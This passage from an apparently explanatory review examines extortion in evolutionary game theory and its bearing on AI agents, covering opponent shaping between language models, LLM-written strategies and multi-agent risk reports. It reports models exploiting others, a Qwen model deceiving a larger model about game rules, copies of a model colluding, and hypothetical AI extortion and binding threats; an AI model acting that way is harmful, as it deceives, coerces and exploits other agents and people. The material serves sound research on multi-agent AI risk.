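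The last step was also less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Pairs trained with the prediction-based method didn't collapse this way. The evidence that mutual extortion can lead to cooperation is therefore stronger for the method designed for this study than for the standard one.

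Weis and colleagues hypothesize that their findings offer a route to cooperation among foundation models, the large models behind current chatbots, because these models also learn in context and train on varied data. But the networks in the study had a memory of 128 numbers and played a single game with two possible moves. A language model begins with habits learned from human writing, and training on varied text differs from playing thousands of scored games against unidentified opponents. Meulemans co-wrote the study, so it extends his earlier explanation but isn't an independent test of it.

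### Opponent shaping with language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can shape another's learning. Both players were Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In each round, the model received a description of the game and the last pair of moves, and answered with a single word or letter. One player, the naive learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games, to maximise its total score over all five. The shaper's prompt also included a count of how often each outcome had occurred.

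They trained pairs of models and then had them play 100 further games. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Players who choose at random break even, but the shaper won nearly every round.

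The prisoner's dilemma result is harsher for the opponent than extortion. The opponent earned far less than the 1 point it could have secured by always defecting, and Garcia Segura and colleagues note that no extortionate strategy could have earned the shaper as much as 3.96. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally cut it almost to nothing. The opponent may have kept cooperating because a learner that rarely defects has few chances to learn that defecting would earn it more.

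The shaper did almost as well against opponents that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving a naive learner a summary of past moves didn't make it a successful shaper, so the extra information alone can't explain the result. The shaper updated more slowly than its opponent, much like the slower side that has the advantage when two populations coevolve. But it also trained on its total score over five games, so the experiment doesn't show that slowness alone would have been enough.

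Shaping can also help both players. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff, while its opponent kept the usual incentive to defect. Two naive learners still ended up defecting and earned 1 each. With a shaper, the opponent learned to cooperate and earned 2.86. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but either can safely catch a hare alone. The average payoff in that game rose from 1.30 to 3.96 with a shaper.

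These results apply most directly to language models that keep training on their own interactions. Once a model's weights are fixed, a shaper can influence only what the model does in context, which this study didn't measure. Garcia Segura and colleagues also point out that they used one small model and didn't let the players talk.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, let the players talk in one of their games, Trust-and-Split. Each round, two players divide ten coins. Each holds a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each sends the other one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they tell the truth and always give the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If both always demand everything,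 they split the coins evenly and average 27.5.

Piche and colleagues first trained language models with ordinary reinforcement learning, so each model learned to maximise its own score. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in this game, in the prisoner's dilemma and in a third game about dividing objects. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated to some extent at first but stopped with training. Small networks had similarly learned to defect under naive learning.

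They then applied a form of opponent shaping called Advantage Alignment to Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of a move is how much better it turned out than the player's average. Advantage Alignment trains player 1 on the adjusted value

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

where $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the two players' advantages in round t, γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the effect. If recent rounds have gone well for player 1, the sum is positive, and training reinforces moves that help player 2. If they have gone badly, it reinforces moves that hurt player 2. Reciprocity is therefore built into the training rule, although the model still has to learn how to practise it in each game.

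The next table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperators are models that Piche and colleagues trained to maximise the two players' combined score.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
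| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |

The Advantage Alignment models lost little to greedy opponents and cooperated fairly well with each other. They also took somewhat more than an equal share from opponents that always cooperated. The best programs in Knight and colleagues' tournament behaved similarly, exploiting only opponents that gave in.

A model that isn't learning can also be exploited. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which they set to reason only briefly. The smaller model learned to take most of the coins, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, gave a similar result. When the fixed opponent was an Advantage Alignment model instead, the Qwen model learned to cooperate, which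 earned it the most.

The method isn't yet dependable. Two of the eight Qwen runs produced greedy agents, and when Piche and colleagues tried it on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced garbled text. Training also requires access to the other player's advantages, which a company would rarely have for a competitor's agent.

No one has shown that any of these language models learned extortion in the strict sense. They learned to play greedily, to exploit a slow learner almost completely, or to reciprocate.

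### Learning to enforce an equal split

An agent can also learn the kind of control that extortion relies on and use it to keep payoffs equal. McAvoy and colleagues trained what they call an enforcer to find a strategy that maintains a given relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, rather than to raise its own score.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, Ann's babysitting puts Bea 4 points ahead, since Bea gains 3 and Ann loses 1. If Bea sits the following week, the lead disappears. So Bea can keep their payoffs equal by doing each week what Ann did the week before, which is tit-for-tat. In more complicated games, it is harder to see how one player can offset a lead. McAvoy and colleagues proved that an agent can enforce a linear relation between the players' payoffs if it can balance a running account from each round to the next. Their algorithm trains one neural network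 to choose moves and another to keep the account, adjusting both to reduce the error.

The opponents only had to give the enforcer varied experience, so they didn't need to learn. With the conventional payoffs and games that lasted 100 rounds on average, the enforcer played 100 random memory-one opponents in succession. Its early strategy was easy to exploit. By the end, it and its opponents earned nearly the same payoffs when it played 10,000 other random opponents. A selfish opponent would do best against this final strategy by cooperating fully.

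The method also worked in a game with two levels of cooperation. Mild cooperation lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other's by 3, while full cooperation lowered it by 2.5 and raised the other's by 4, so two players did best if both chose the mild form. The enforcer learned to make mild cooperation the most profitable choice for a selfish opponent, although nobody had specified which outcome was best.

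The enforcer learned how to keep the payoffs equal, but McAvoy and colleagues chose that target. The same algorithm accepts other linear targets, so someone could use it to look for an extortionate strategy by specifying a two-to-one split of the gains. The team preferred equality partly because fair strategies do much better than extortionate ones when playing against copies of themselves.

Making cooperation profitable doesn't guarantee that the opponent will learn to cooperate. In another test, the players faced a prisoner's dilemma only occasionally, and no move earned anything in the rounds between. McAvoy and colleagues paired the enforcer with a simple selfish learner 100 times. Average payoffs rose for both players, and some learners soon reached full cooperation. Others got stuck at low payoffs even though the enforcer had made cooperation their best choice.

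## What happens when strategies written by language models compete?

A language model can also write a strategy in advance and let a program play it, as the entrants to Axelrod's tournaments did. Researchers can then put many of these programs into a population and see which kinds spread. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) chose this method in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* partly because language models often play badly when they have to pick one move at a time. Some fail to notice that an opponent is copying their moves. People can also inspect and test a written strategy before they use it.

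### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral programs

Willis and colleagues asked two leading models of the time, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to each come up with 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models described their strategies in ordinary language, and ChatGPT-4o turned all the descriptions into code.

They repeated this with three styles of prompt. With the default prompt, the model was given an explanation of the game and told to write a strategy. With the "refine" prompt, it also had to criticise and rewrite its strategy. The "prose" prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the story was about academic scientists, but complied when it was about commercial engineers.

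The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds with the conventional payoffs. This table shows the average points per round for the programs that ChatGPT-4o wrote with the default prompt. Each column gives one kind of program's scores against the three kinds of opponent.

| Opponent | Aggressive program | Cooperative program | Neutral program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
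| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Cooperative and neutral programs hardly differed. Both usually began by cooperating and then played much like tit-for-tat. Aggressive programs usually began by defecting. They outscored the cooperative programs they met, but scored less against them than another cooperative program would have.

Selection followed a Moran process with 12 players. Each player had one of the three attitudes and, for every match, drew one of that attitude's 25 programs at random. A run ended when all 12 players had the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of winning would equal its starting share of the players.

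When the three attitudes started with four players each, the aggressive one took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, well below the one-third expected by chance. When eight of the 12 players started as aggressive, they took over in 35% to 66% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance. Willis and colleagues also ran versions in which each move had a 10% chance of flipping. Aggression usually did better in these, possibly because players found it harder to tell deliberate defection from an accident.

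### The same test with newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition, up from 100. The next table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over. Each range covers the three prompts, and the last two rows give the original results.

| Model that wrote the programs | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
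|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13–19% | 16–28% | 35–66% | 59–63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16% | 15–37% | 36–50% | 41–61% |

From an equal start without noise, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of new model and prompt. Some of these wins were very narrow, such as 49% to 48% over the neutral attitude, and the cooperative and neutral attitudes often play almost identically. The low success rate of aggression is therefore better evidence of a cooperative tendency than these 10 wins.

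Aggressive players held two thirds of the places at the start, so by chance alone they would win 67% of the time. The highest figure in the table is 77%, so most of their victories in that column reflect their larger starting share. Zúñiga Bolívar writes that two of the 12 combinations exceeded the chance level, but three of the published figures do, at 77%, 73% and 70%. The third is close enough to 67% that luck could explain it.

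Payoffs after an "aggressive" victory can also differ widely. With the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote aggressive programs that earned 1.00 a round from each other, the payoff of permanent mutual defection. After the model had criticised and rewritten its strategies, the aggressive ones earned 2.43 from each other. In runs without noise that started with an aggressive majority, the rewritten programs took over 59% of the time, compared with 12% for the originals.

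Willis and colleagues had seen aggressive programs improve in the same way, by cooperating more. They warned that self-criticism could be dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. The warning is reasonable, but the aggression that spreads most easily in this case is also much milder.

Zúñiga Bolívar's study is a single-author preprint, and it keeps the population at 12. Each model wrote only one set of 75 strategies per prompt, so the 500 runs show how much luck affects selection among those strategies, but not how much the results would change if the model wrote a new set. In the first version of the study, two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets contained only 21 and seven strategies. A correction completed them, which changed the attitude that won most often in one condition.

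### Groups of four and groups of 64

The same research group later moved from pairs to larger groups, with much worse results. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three small models for "collective" strategies, which put the group first, and "selfish" ones, which put the individual first. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games:

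- In the public goods game, contributions doubled in value, as in the playground example.
- In a collective-risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half of the group contributed.
- In a shared-resource game, players harvested a stock that could run out if too many of them took a lot at once.

Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the programs could see only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

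The simulation had 512 users, each with an AI assistant. After every set of games, users compared their payoffs with those of a randomly chosen peer and sometimes copied that peer's choice of model and attitude. The next table shows the population after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
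|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 89% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 91% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 44% | 81% | 91% | 15% |

The population size was 512 throughout, so these results concern group size. In the public goods game, contributors recover only about 3% of what they put in when the group has 64 members. Willis and colleagues suggest another reason why small groups did better. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users, and its members will earn a lot and attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never be made up only of such users.

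Zúñiga Bolívar says this outcome seems to conflict with the cooperative tendency in the 12-player experiment, and asks whether the larger population or the different kind of selection explains the difference. The comparison between groups of four and groups of 64 suggests that group size explains much of it, but can't settle the question because the two experiments also differ in their games, prompts and most of their models, and the later one didn't include two-player games.

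The success of selfish users also does not show that they used extortion. The limit given earlier for public goods games means that one player in a group of 64 can enforce an extortion factor of at most 2.03. An extortioner at that limit would look like an ordinary free-rider.

### Do models from different companies play differently?

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, report that each company's models have a recognisable style. They had models choose every move instead of writing a strategy in advance. In most of their tournaments, the population of 24 consisted of two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten standard strategies. Models and strategies that scored above average gained copies over five phases.

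The models played most differently when each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2% of the time and grew from two players to 16. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and died out. Defecting is the right choice in such a short game, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless. Even against an opponent who never forgives, a player expects 5.33 points from defecting at once and only 4 from cooperating throughout.

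When the chance of the game ending was 10%, cooperating throughout against the same opponent was worth 30 points and defecting was worth 14. Gemini then cooperated 85% of the time and GPT-4o mini 88%. The two models therefore differ mainly in how they respond to a short game, and Gemini's response was more sensible.

In a further tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined the other two models. It was the most forgiving of the three, cooperating 63% of the time after the opponent had exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Each model started with four players, and Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two players may be luck.

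Other experiments don't produce a stable ranking of companies. In Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player game, GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest rates of aggressive takeover among the four models. But in the groups of 64, 65% of users ended up choosing selfish GPT-5.4 Mini in the public goods game, and 80% did in the collective-risk game.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes another experiment, published by Vallinder and Hughes in 2024, in which agents played a donor game for ten generations. The better-performing half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. However, the newcomers' strategies may have shifted in a particular direction even without selection. The 2026 market experiment therefore includes a neutral condition, in which agents change but higher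 earnings bring no advantage.

In Zúñiga Bolívar's comparison, each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so differences in the results could come from programming skill as well as strategy. Results also varied between models from the same company. With the default prompt, an equal start and no noise, aggression took over in 14% of runs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and in only 2% with each of the other three models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone choosing a model would learn more from testing it in the relevant game than from knowing which company made it.

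### Programs that read each other's code

The programs described so far had access only to their opponents' moves. In an open-source game, each program receives the other's code before it plays, so it can respond to what the opponent would do as well as what it has done. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand such code. The models had to predict whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right about 88% of the time.

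They then gave agents built on the model Kimi-K2 one of three instructions. Cooperative agents had to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone. Deceptive agents could mislead opponents, including through the way they wrote their code. The third kind was told only to maximise its payoff. Each agent wrote a program, then rewrote it over ten rounds, each time after seeing the opponent's program and the result.

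Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equations. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mixture determined which prevailed. In the Coin Game, where players on a grid can take each other's coins, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture.

Agents may have cooperated partly because the prisoner's dilemma is simple. They soon settled on short programs similar to tit-for-tat, which are easy to write and hard to exploit. In the Coin Game, programs must also plan movements, and they grew more complicated over time. Deceptive agents gained little from deception in either game.

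In principle, readable code could help extortioners spare each other. A tag fails once defectors can copy it, but a program that copies an extortioner's entire code will also play like an extortioner. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't test this. They used a language model to check the programs for five features, including attempts at exploitation and feints, but none of the five amounts to extortion. After the first round of rewriting, the programs also relied less on reading the opponent's code.

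### Aggressive programs are not necessarily extortioners

A program is labelled "aggressive" because a researcher asked a model to write an aggressive strategy, so it may not be an extortioner. An extortioner has to cooperate often enough that its opponent scores more by cooperating. The aggressive programs that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote with the default prompt cooperated in fewer than 3% of rounds with cooperative programs, so most of them seem closer to always-defect.

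Average payoffs usually can't distinguish an extortioner from a constant defector, because both end up in mutual defection against tit-for-tat, and most of the cooperative programs resembled tit-for-tat. But the aggressive programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote with the prose prompt earned an average of 1.80 a round against cooperative ones, which earned 0.985. With this game's payoffs, an extortioner's opponent can't average less than 1 a round in a long match, so at least some of the aggressive programs were not extortioners.

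The selection experiments could not have detected the spread of extortion either, because players inherited an attitude and drew a new program for each match. Even if one of the 25 aggressive programs had been an effective extortioner, it could not have spread without the other 24.

Payne and Alloui-Cros come closer to the necessary measurement by reporting how often each model cooperated after each of the four outcomes. The table compares Press and Dyson's example of an extortioner with the rates from the tournament in which each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round.

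| Player | after R | after S | after T | after P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Extortioner, χ = 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |

Both models almost always continue mutual cooperation, whereas an extortioner sometimes breaks it off. Calculated from the published rates, the extortionate strategy nearest to Gemini's has a χ of about 3.8 and is 0.37 away. GPT-4o mini is slightly nearer to extortion, at 0.26, although it is the more cooperative of the two. Hilbe and colleagues counted only strategies within 0.1 as close to extortion, so neither model qualifies. Gemini is harsh mainly in refusing to forgive, which is different from demanding a larger share.

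These distances are rough because the rates combine games against many opponents and the matches averaged only about nine rounds, whereas Knight and colleagues used 2,000 rounds per match to measure extortion. A model might also extort some opponents and cooperate with others, as the best programs in their tournament did, and an average would hide this.

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open language models play 30 rounds against extortionate and generous programs adapted from the experiment with students in Kiel and Hamburg. Models trained mainly to follow instructions were often slow to retaliate and easy to exploit. Models trained to reason before answering tended to favour immediate payoffs, which undermined cooperation. Reminding them to maximise their total over all rounds made several reciprocate more.

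A model that keeps cooperating earns as much as it can from a fixed extortioner, but it also provides the payoffs that extortioners depend on. Jung and colleagues didn't let strategies spread through a population, so their results can't show whether such compliance would sustain extortion in one. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) suggests that not all models are so compliant. In a tournament against 240 standard strategies, language models tended to be generous but retaliated when provoked.

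No published study appears to have measured extortion factors in the play of language models, or in the strategies they write.

### Would a larger population change the results?

No published experiment appears to have varied the population size while selection acted on strategies written by language models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) calculates how strategies would evolve in a population of 100, but only for four standard rules and only at that size. It therefore remains untested whether strategies written by language models also change from extortion in small populations to cooperation in large ones.

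The payoffs from the first experiment suggest that population size could matter. In that experiment, ChatGPT-4o's default programs produced the highest rate of aggressive takeover without noise, at 66%. When eight of the 12 players are aggressive, each aggressive player has seven aggressive opponents, while each cooperative player has eight. Both types average 1.94 a round under the payoffs in the first table, so neither has an advantage, which is consistent with a takeover rate so close to chance.

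In a very large population with the same proportions, aggressive and cooperative players face the same mix of opponents. Aggressive players average 1.93 and cooperative players 2.03, so aggression declines. Aggressive players would average more than cooperative ones only if they made up more than about 76% of the population. The aggressive programs won two thirds of the time among 12 players, but from the same starting proportions they would almost always lose among many thousands, provided that the average payoffs stayed the same and no player made mistakes.

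## How far do these results apply to threats among many AI agents?

In the 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks draws on Press and Dyson's result to argue that AI agents may use extortion to gain resources or power. He notes that an extortioner's partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma does best by giving in. He also points out that ransomware costs billions of dollars a year and that terrorist groups such as ISIS raise much of their income by taking hostages.

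Hendrycks says that extortion strategies rarely win tournaments, do badly against each other, and persist where they seldom meet, as in a small population. He also warns that the models rest on fragile assumptions. His account largely agrees with the population studies, but he also counts natural selection among the conditions that help extortion, and writes that extortion strategies seldom die out altogether. In the models, both claims hold only in special cases, such as very small populations.

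*Game Theory*, the chapter's page on the book's website, calls extortion strategies "often successful" in the repeated game without stating the conditions. That is hard to reconcile with the tournament of 204 strategies, where three extortioners finished near the bottom.

A hostage-taker or a ransomware gang threatens to destroy something the victim already has, whereas Bea only stops doing favours. So the success of ransomware is a reason to worry about AI agents whether or not extortioners die out in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma.

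Hendrycks adds reasons specific to AI for concern about extortion. AI agents could make more effective threats if they plan better than people and pursue their goals for longer. They could also be easier to threaten if they care impartially about everyone and respond accurately to the scale of a harm. In the worst case he considers, an AI system threatens to create and torture vast numbers of digital minds. He thinks such extortion may be improbable but so harmful that it deserves attention.

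In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents may extort, but they don't base this on the prisoner's dilemma. They expect agents to find private information they could threaten to reveal, or to hack other AI systems and restrict their resources. They treat selection as a separate source of risk, because developers and users keep some agents and discard others, and competition could favour aggressive or vengeful ones. They recommend studying this with evolutionary game theory, but say researchers still have to establish which of its concepts fit AI systems.

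Two other works examine what makes a threat feasible. Baumann, in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, considers what each side stands to lose, whether the threat is credible, and how other agents react. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, counts carrying out a threat as a failure of cooperation, because doing so also leaves the threatener worse off and may provoke retaliation.

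Clifton expects less conflict if one actor dominates, but doubts that the relationship between conflict and the number of actors is simple. The population results support that doubt, because extortion is impossible with one player, easiest with two or three, and harder with many. Reducing many actors to a handful could therefore make extortion more likely.

### Do AI agents fit the model?

Bea can threaten to withhold next week's favour only if she and her partner will meet again. To enforce a two-to-one split in the standard donation game, the game must last at least 3.5 rounds on average. Many dealings between software agents may be shorter than that. As Hammond and colleagues note, people can easily create and delete agents, so an agent may never meet the same partner twice, or may not recognise it. In such cases, extortion in Press and Dyson's sense is impossible, but so is the reciprocity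 that keeps defectors out, so agents will probably just defect.

Reputation could partly replace repeated meetings. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, so that its record follows it from one partner to the next. An agent could also use its identifier to become known for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and then escape punishment.

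The models also assume that players copy whoever earns the most. Their results apply if a company keeps the agent with the highest total earnings, but not if it keeps the one that most often earns more than its counterpart. A leaderboard that ranked negotiating agents by head-to-head wins would favour an extortioner over win-stay, lose-shift in a population of any size. Hammond and colleagues similarly warn about selecting AI systems for their performance relative to others. Developers could select against extortion by testing for it and withdrawing the agents that practise it, which the models leave out.

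The number of players is less obvious. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many AI agents. Ten thousand agents that run on two models might amount to only two strategies, which seems similar to the tiny populations in which extortion thrives. But copies of an AI model can meet each other, whereas a player in the standard evolutionary models never meets itself.

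Suppose one model extorts with χ = 2 and the other plays win-stay, lose-shift. The table gives their average payoffs per round in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Who plays | Extortioner | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two individual players | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Two models with equal numbers of copies that meet at random | 0.42 | 1.21 |

The extortionate model loses its lead because half of its copies' games are against each other and earn nothing. Extortion lost its advantage in small populations for the same reason when Hilbe and colleagues let simulated players meet themselves. A small number of models therefore helps extortion only if copies of the same model rarely deal with each other, or if they treat each other differently from outsiders.

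The extortionate model's copies might cooperate with each other. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. If the copies cooperated with each other and extorted everyone else, they would average 1.42 in the example above, more than the other model's 1.21. They would stay ahead as long as they made up more than 42% of the population, the threshold given earlier for extortioners with tags.

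Tags fail when others can fake them, but software may make faking harder. Hammond and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods for checking which agent someone is really running. Reliable identification would help extortioners spare each other, but it would also help everyone else recognise and avoid them. Which effect is larger depends on who uses the information, and the population models don't settle that.

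Finally, two AI agents may adapt at very different speeds. A company can leave a model's weights unchanged for months while the other agent adjusts within one conversation. This resembles the earlier case of slow-evolving hosts and fast-evolving symbionts, in which extortion lasted in the slower population. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that opponent shaping had not yet carried over to language models. The experiment with Gemma models later that year showed that it could. In that experiment, too, the shaper updated more slowly than its victim.

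A fixed model benefits from being slow to adapt only if it already follows an extortionate rule and the two sides come from separate populations. If it always cooperates, adaptable agents can learn to exploit it.

### Withheld favours and destroyed property

Even if AI agents met all these assumptions, the prisoner's dilemma would leave out the most serious threats. Hilbe and colleagues point out that P, the payoff from which they measure an extortioner's surplus, is the game's maximin value, the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Ann can always secure P by defecting. Bea can permanently refuse to babysit, but she can't leave Ann worse off than if they had never helped each other. (The trained agents that pushed learners below P could do so only because the learners kept cooperating.) By contrast, an attacker who encrypts a company's files lowers the payoff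 the company can guarantee, and may need to do so only once.

Baumann gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob pays her $1,000.

According to Baumann, extortion works well only when three conditions hold. The threatener must have a lot to gain compared with what he could lose. The target must have little to gain by refusing compared with what she could lose. And the threat must hurt the target much more than the threatener. Press and Dyson's extortioners fail the last condition. When Ann stops cooperating, Bea, the extortioner, loses two points for each point that Ann loses, so Ann's refusal puts pressure on her. Bob's refusal puts very little pressure on Alice, because she loses only $1 for every $20 that he loses if she presses her button.

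This changes how many people have to refuse. Imagine a large population in which strangers meet once and don't trade. A few of them have Alice's button, make her demand of everyone they meet, and always carry out the threat if the other person refuses. If a share z of the population refuses, a threatener's average gain per meeting is

$$1000\,(1-z)-500\,z$$

Threatening is profitable unless more than two thirds of the population refuse. A demand of $9,000 is profitable unless about 95% refuse, and the target still loses less by paying it than by refusing. In the repeated donation game, by contrast, one refuser in eight was enough to keep out extortioners with χ = 2, and one in four was enough for any χ. Extortioners in that game had to earn more than honest cooperators, while these threateners give up nothing by making threats. If strangers traded and threateners lost that trade, fewer refusers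 would be needed to make threats unprofitable.

Threateners also need not do badly against each other. Two extortioners like Bea earn nothing together, but two like Alice who both give in exchange $1,000. In a population where everyone pays when threatened, threateners earn $1,000 more per meeting than other people, however common they become. But if two threateners refuse each other, both press their buttons and lose everything. The limit on extortion in large populations could therefore be missing or much stronger, depending on how threateners respond to threats.

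These figures extend Baumann's example and don't come from a simulation. They also assume that threateners always follow through, although pressing the button after a refusal costs the threatener $500 and gains them nothing. If the threat isn't credible, Bob can ignore it. Hammond and colleagues worry that AI agents will make threats more credible by binding themselves to carry them out. The ability to make binding commitments would also make ransomware more effective, because victims are more likely to pay an attacker who can guarantee to restore their data.

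Clifton describes a further danger, a race to commit first. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. If drivers can see each other's commitments, they might avoid such crashes, but each also has more reason to commit.

Retaliation is one defence. In Baumann's extension of the example, Bob has a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it when Alice carries out her threat, a refusal costs her $2,500 in all. Under the same assumptions as before, her threat stops being profitable once 29% of the population refuse, instead of 67%. But each carried-out threat now destroys $13,500 instead of $10,500.

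### When players pay to do harm

Biologists have long studied spite, which earlier helped to explain why extortion survives in small populations. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, give a condition under which selection favours harming others indiscriminately:

$$\frac{H}{N-1} > c$$

Here c is the initial cost to the individual who does the harm, H is the harm to others, and N is the number of individuals who compete with each other. Harming a competitor reduces competition for everyone else, including the individual who did the harm. That individual gets a larger share of this benefit when N is smaller.

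Patel and colleagues therefore call such behaviour selfish, and reserve the word spite for harm that leaves the individual worse off overall. Their equations show that spite in this strict sense can evolve only if individuals can direct harm at those less related to them. They also re-examined an older model of animals that defend more territory than they need. In that model, the territory size that evolves is inversely proportional to population size.

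Alice's button costs her $500 and does $10,000 of harm, 20 times as much. If everyone refuses and she presses it each time, she still loses less than each victim in populations of up to 20 people. If everyone retaliates as Bob does, the limit falls to five. For Bea's kind of extortion with χ = 2, four players were enough for a newcomer to come out ahead of the extortioners. Destructive threats can therefore bring a relative advantage in larger populations than withheld favours can, provided that the harm is large compared with its cost.

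The relevant population size is the number of individuals that compete, which can be far smaller than the whole population. *Spite versus cheats*, a study of bacteria that harm other strains, is consistent with this. In its model, spite does best when competition is mostly local and the spiteful strain is neither very rare nor very common in its patch.

Other work uses the ultimatum game, where a spiteful player offers little and rejects low offers. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (2017) reports that larger populations weakened selfishness and spite and strengthened altruism, although fairness remained dominant at every size. In *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty found an exception when some players were prejudiced, treating each other better than outsiders. Once this difference in treatment passed a threshold, spite suddenly became common,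 and the jump was clearer in larger populations. Under strong selection, though, spite became less frequent as the population grew. Recognising one's own kind can thus sustain harmful behaviour in large populations, much as tags can sustain extortion. But rejecting an offer only prevents a gain, so a spiteful player in this game can't destroy what someone already has.

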